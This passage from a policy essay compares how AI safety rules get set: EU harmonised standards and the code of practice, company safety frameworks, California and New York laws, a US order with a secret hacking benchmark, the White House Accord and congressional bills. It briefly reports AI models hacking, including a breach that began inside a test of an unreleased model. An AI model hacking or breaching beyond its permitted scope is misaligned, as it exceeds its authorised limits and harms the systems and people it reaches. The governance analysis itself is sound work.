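But none of the four can vote, because only national bodies can. In slides for a January 2026 event, which CEN and CENELEC (2026) published, ETUC said it does not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth". It also said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part.

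The Commission's main argument against expert-group rules was that they would bar anyone with a conflict of interest, including everyone who works for an AI provider, and so deprive the committee of the people who know most about the technology. This is a strong argument against excluding experts but a much weaker one against disclosure, since JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and keep them all. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

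In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote again that important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more transparency. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work, and was trying to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

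The finding clears the Commission of running the process improperly, but it does not establish whether companies dominate JTC 21. Outsiders could judge that better if they knew whom the experts work for.

### The unfinished standards

EN 18286 met the target of late 2026. Other standards that JTC 21 was preparing for the Act had further to go when ETUC and the national bodies last reported on them:

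| Draft | Subject | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to the Commission after December 2025; a German listing shows a June 2026 edition, since withdrawn |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under redrafting in December 2025 after the Commission asked for changes |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission by February 2026, before the enquiry |
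| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission around February 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |

The German listing, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives no reason for the withdrawal. National bodies withdraw drafts for ordinary reasons, such as a newer version, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the project has failed.

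The Commission does not write standards, but it has considerable power over them before any vote takes place, because a committee that wants its text to have legal effect has little choice but to satisfy the Commission. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, Commission officials listed improvements it needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite.

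The Commission also has a stronger power, which it has so far avoided using. Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications" to replace missing or inadequate standards. Farrell and Simcoe's work on deadlines suggests that such a threat can push a divided committee towards agreement. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to write any specifications, though it would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. The threat is therefore less convincing to committee members who are only working slowly.

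### More time for everyone

The EU changed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Companies would then not have had to follow the rules before they had the tools to do so. But a company that disliked the rules would also have had a reason to prolong the standards committee's debates, since each month of delay could have postponed its obligations.

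The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It sets fixed dates, which removes most of that incentive. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

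The postponement spares companies from guessing what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and later finding that the standard requires a different one. But it also makes people such as job applicants and benefit claimants, who did not cause the delay, wait longer for the Act's protection.

The Commission also proposed a new standardisation law on 6 October 2026 to make the whole system faster. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the law would set clearer deadlines, increase transparency, allow more use of alternatives to standards, and cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to the Official Journal, so JTC 21 was slow only compared with the Act's timetable.

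Even the new timetable is tight. EN 18286 took exactly a year to go from the working group's agreement to the Official Journal, including one failed vote. At that pace, a draft that left its working group in early December 2026 would gain legal force just as the first high-risk rules began to apply, leaving companies no time to put it into practice.

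## What happens when governments and companies set the rules themselves?

CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to get one AI standard into EU law. By then companies and governments had settled many of the same questions in other ways. Some developers write their own rules, some have signed rules negotiated under a regulator, the US government has set a threshold in secret, and six companies have made a joint pledge. All of these methods are quicker than a standards committee, mostly because fewer people can block the text.

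### Rules that companies write for themselves

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which explains the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR compared twelve of these in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their headings are similar enough that they could make it look as if the industry already had a standard. Most companies set capability thresholds, describe how they protect model weights and limit misuse, state the conditions for halting a release, and explain who is responsible and how the policy can change.

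The thresholds themselves are harder to compare. Four companies published these tests for biological or chemical weapons in 2025:

| Company | Test in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does the model give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021? |
| Anthropic | Does the model significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons? |
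| Meta | Would the model uniquely enable someone to carry out a whole catastrophic scenario? |
| xAI | Does the model, with its safeguards on, answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests? |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta measured what a model can do, while xAI measured how often its safeguards fail. xAI's limit is a 95% refusal rate, the same as the pass mark in China's generative AI standard. Even the companies that test capabilities can reach different results for the same model. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for an attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some of them.

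Suppose an attack takes five difficult steps and a model gives expert help with four. Meta could release the model without further safeguards, arguing that four steps aren't enough to produce a weapon. A company that acts on partial signs of danger would add safeguards, because an attacker might get help with the fifth step elsewhere. Both positions are reasonable, and a company that writes its own framework can choose either.

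A company that sets its own rules can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its apparent promise to pause in February 2026.

### What California and New York added

California's SB 53 made these documents a legal requirement. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

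The law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each company sets its own thresholds for recognising that risk and decides which safeguards are adequate. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules but not for setting weak ones. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

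Even checking whether a company has followed its framework can be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI was thus interpreting a rule it had written itself, and although a regulator could disagree, it would have to start from the company's wording.

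New York nearly gave that judgement to the courts. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", leaving courts to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. Developers objected that they could not know in advance what a court would accept. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York still gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, 72 hours, and sets up an office to oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

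Other states have since added outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process to validate AI auditors. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework.

### A code negotiated under a regulator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less freedom. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code explains how they can do so. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The Commission organised the work and then judged whether the result was adequate. Participants could criticise drafts but not vote on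 them, which helps explain why the experts finished in about ten months.

Outside evaluation was one of the disputed subjects. Under the first draft, from November 2024, developers were to involve independent experts as appropriate, so a developer could decide that outsiders were unnecessary. By the third draft, in March 2025, the code required outside assessment before release, except for models that were safe enough. The final text keeps this requirement unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. One search method suggested in the code is a public call lasting 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

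The second exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the rule for powerful new models, where it matters most. Such a model could reach the market without an outside check if the only qualified teams are busy, or if they refuse because the developer offers them too little access.

The list of harms changed too. The second draft, from December 2024, required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers should consider. The final code requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more choice about which of those to pursue.

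One argument for the change is that discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and other laws cover the hiring tool or credit system built on it. But if the model itself is biased, thousands of such tools can inherit the bias, and only the developer can correct it at the source.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules as overreach. A standards committee would have had to address such objections or outvote the companies that raised them, but the code's drafters could publish it without Meta's agreement because Meta was free to stay out.

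A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still comply with the EU AI Act and show that it does in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has implemented the code poorly.

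Each developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code is stricter about the steps a developer must take than about the result. Its advantage over SB 53 is that a regulator can challenge the criteria themselves, as well as a company's failure to follow them.

### A threshold set in secret

In the United States, the government has made one of these decisions itself. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, reports that the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".

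The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Under the order, the developer would next release the model to "trusted partners", chosen together with the government, before releasing it to the general public. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The order specifies who sets the threshold and how long the government can have the model. The public does not know what the benchmark contains, what score meets the threshold, or what officials will do if they dislike what they find. By early November, the administration had not published the framework for dealing with developers. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could design a biological virus would fall outside it.

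There are good security reasons for keeping the benchmark secret. A realistic test of hacking might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or methods that American agencies use, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions. Even the threshold alone could be useful to a foreign government, since it would show which abilities the NSA fears and perhaps which it can't defend against.

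If the NSA designates one company's model and passes a competitor's, outsiders can't tell whether the models differed or the threshold moved. A company can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, or show that the test was wrong. Researchers who might have found a mistake in the benchmark will never see it. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances, which a large company can arrange more easily than a start-up.

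Those objections apply most strongly to secrecy about the procedure. Driving examiners publish what a candidate must be able to do without publishing the route of the test. The NSA could likewise keep its test material classified but publish the kinds of ability it measures, explain its designations in general terms, and provide a way to appeal. Outsiders still couldn't check the score themselves, but experts from outside the agency who have security clearances could check it for them.

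The order sets no penalty for companies that refuse to take part, but Levi and colleagues expect that refusing may make it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which gave other developers another reason to cooperate. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If they are right, American developers already face something like a licensing requirement with no published criteria.

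### The White House Accord

The administration then took a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

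The signatories promise four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording, which is short enough to set beside its gaps:

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking | Which models count as frontier, and which test results are too dangerous |
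| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | How quickly, and whether the team can stop a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have the controls assessed independently | Who qualifies, what they can see and who reads their report |
| Board committee | To oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | What makes a director independent, and what happens if the committee and management disagree |

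Under the Accord, both the internal team and the outside auditor check whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could pass controls that work as designed but are far too weak. The ban on unintended hacking is the exception, because the Accord specifies a result for it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or a single way to test models, so the companies may have to work out both at these meetings. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could also raise antitrust problems, since competitors who privately agree on how fast to develop a product may be breaking the law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on slowing AI. Formal standards bodies reduce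 this risk by following published procedures and admitting anyone with an interest, which is partly why they are slow.

Reuters reported that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first meeting.

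The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum shared by all six companies or a separate minimum that each company writes. Only a shared minimum would resolve disagreements between them. No draft appears to have been published by early December. On this timetable, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. That could work if the auditors help write the criteria, but they would then be auditing their clients against rules they had agreed with those clients.

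Supporters can fairly say that the Accord produced dates within ten weeks, while Congress had passed nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, and its text says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation think it too risky to leave safety to the companies, especially as models do more of their work alone and reveal less of their reasoning.

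In July 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, 16 of which eventually signed on, covering subjects such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports more progress on testing and cybersecurity than on public reporting, and cautions that the companies might have done some of this work anyway. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said they would.

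Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores show how little an outsider could confirm two years after the pledge. They don't prove that weights were badly protected, since a company may have good security and say little about it. The Accord's auditors could help outsiders confirm more if the companies let them publish.

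### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in who would decide that a developer's controls are good enough:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
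| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who defines adequate controls | The government, in binding safety standards | The regulator, when it approves or refuses a release | Largely developers and their outside verifiers, as there are no binding federal standards |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
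| Before release | Models must meet the standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | The developer needs approval | The government can block a dangerous model |

Whether a model can be released by default matters when officials are undecided. If a developer needs approval, an undecided regulator keeps the model off the market, and the delay hurts the developer and its customers. If the regulator only has a power to block, the model can come out before officials decide, and the public bears the risk. MONITOR takes the first approach and FRONTIER the second. SAFE combines a standard that models must meet with a power to block those that still seem too dangerous.

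SAFE would give government officials the most control over the content of the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Someone at the center would have to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, the same problem OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over when they disagreed about perplexity.

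The center probably could not do all this at its present size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) put its budget at $15 million a year. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe could cost several million dollars a year for each company. At $3 million each, auditing five developers would use the whole budget. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have authorised $100 million a year and allowed higher pay for technical experts.

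FRONTIER would require less of the government because private organisations would do the checking. In the version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, a new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official who can't set the standard could still influence it by choosing who gets a licence to verify. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the July bill's threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and counts later substantial modifications towards the total, which stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting one large training run into two.

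Trahan has since rewritten the bill without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. The July bill would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas the revision overrides only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SAFE and MONITOR also leave stricter state laws in place. Developers would have a national minimum but could still face different rules in California and New York, and the strictest state could set the rule for everyone who sells there.

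A bill's definitions can defeat its purpose, as Lieu's own proposal shows. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have applied to it.

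The order in which the parts of a law take effect matters too. Khan, writing about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, argues that its duties form a sequence, because audits and comparable reports need agreed test methods first. SAFE seems to allow for this, since most of its measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that wait the bill's biggest problem. If the bill became law in March 2027, its standards would not apply until about September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes these as powers for "serious and immediate danger". Until the standards applied, an official would have to recognise such danger without them.

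None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AP notes that Trump has opposed measures that might hold the industry back. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

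Bills may pass more easily if they don't set a required level of protection. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both the large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. Under a law limited to these measures, the public would learn more about what each company does, but each company would still decide how much protection is enough.
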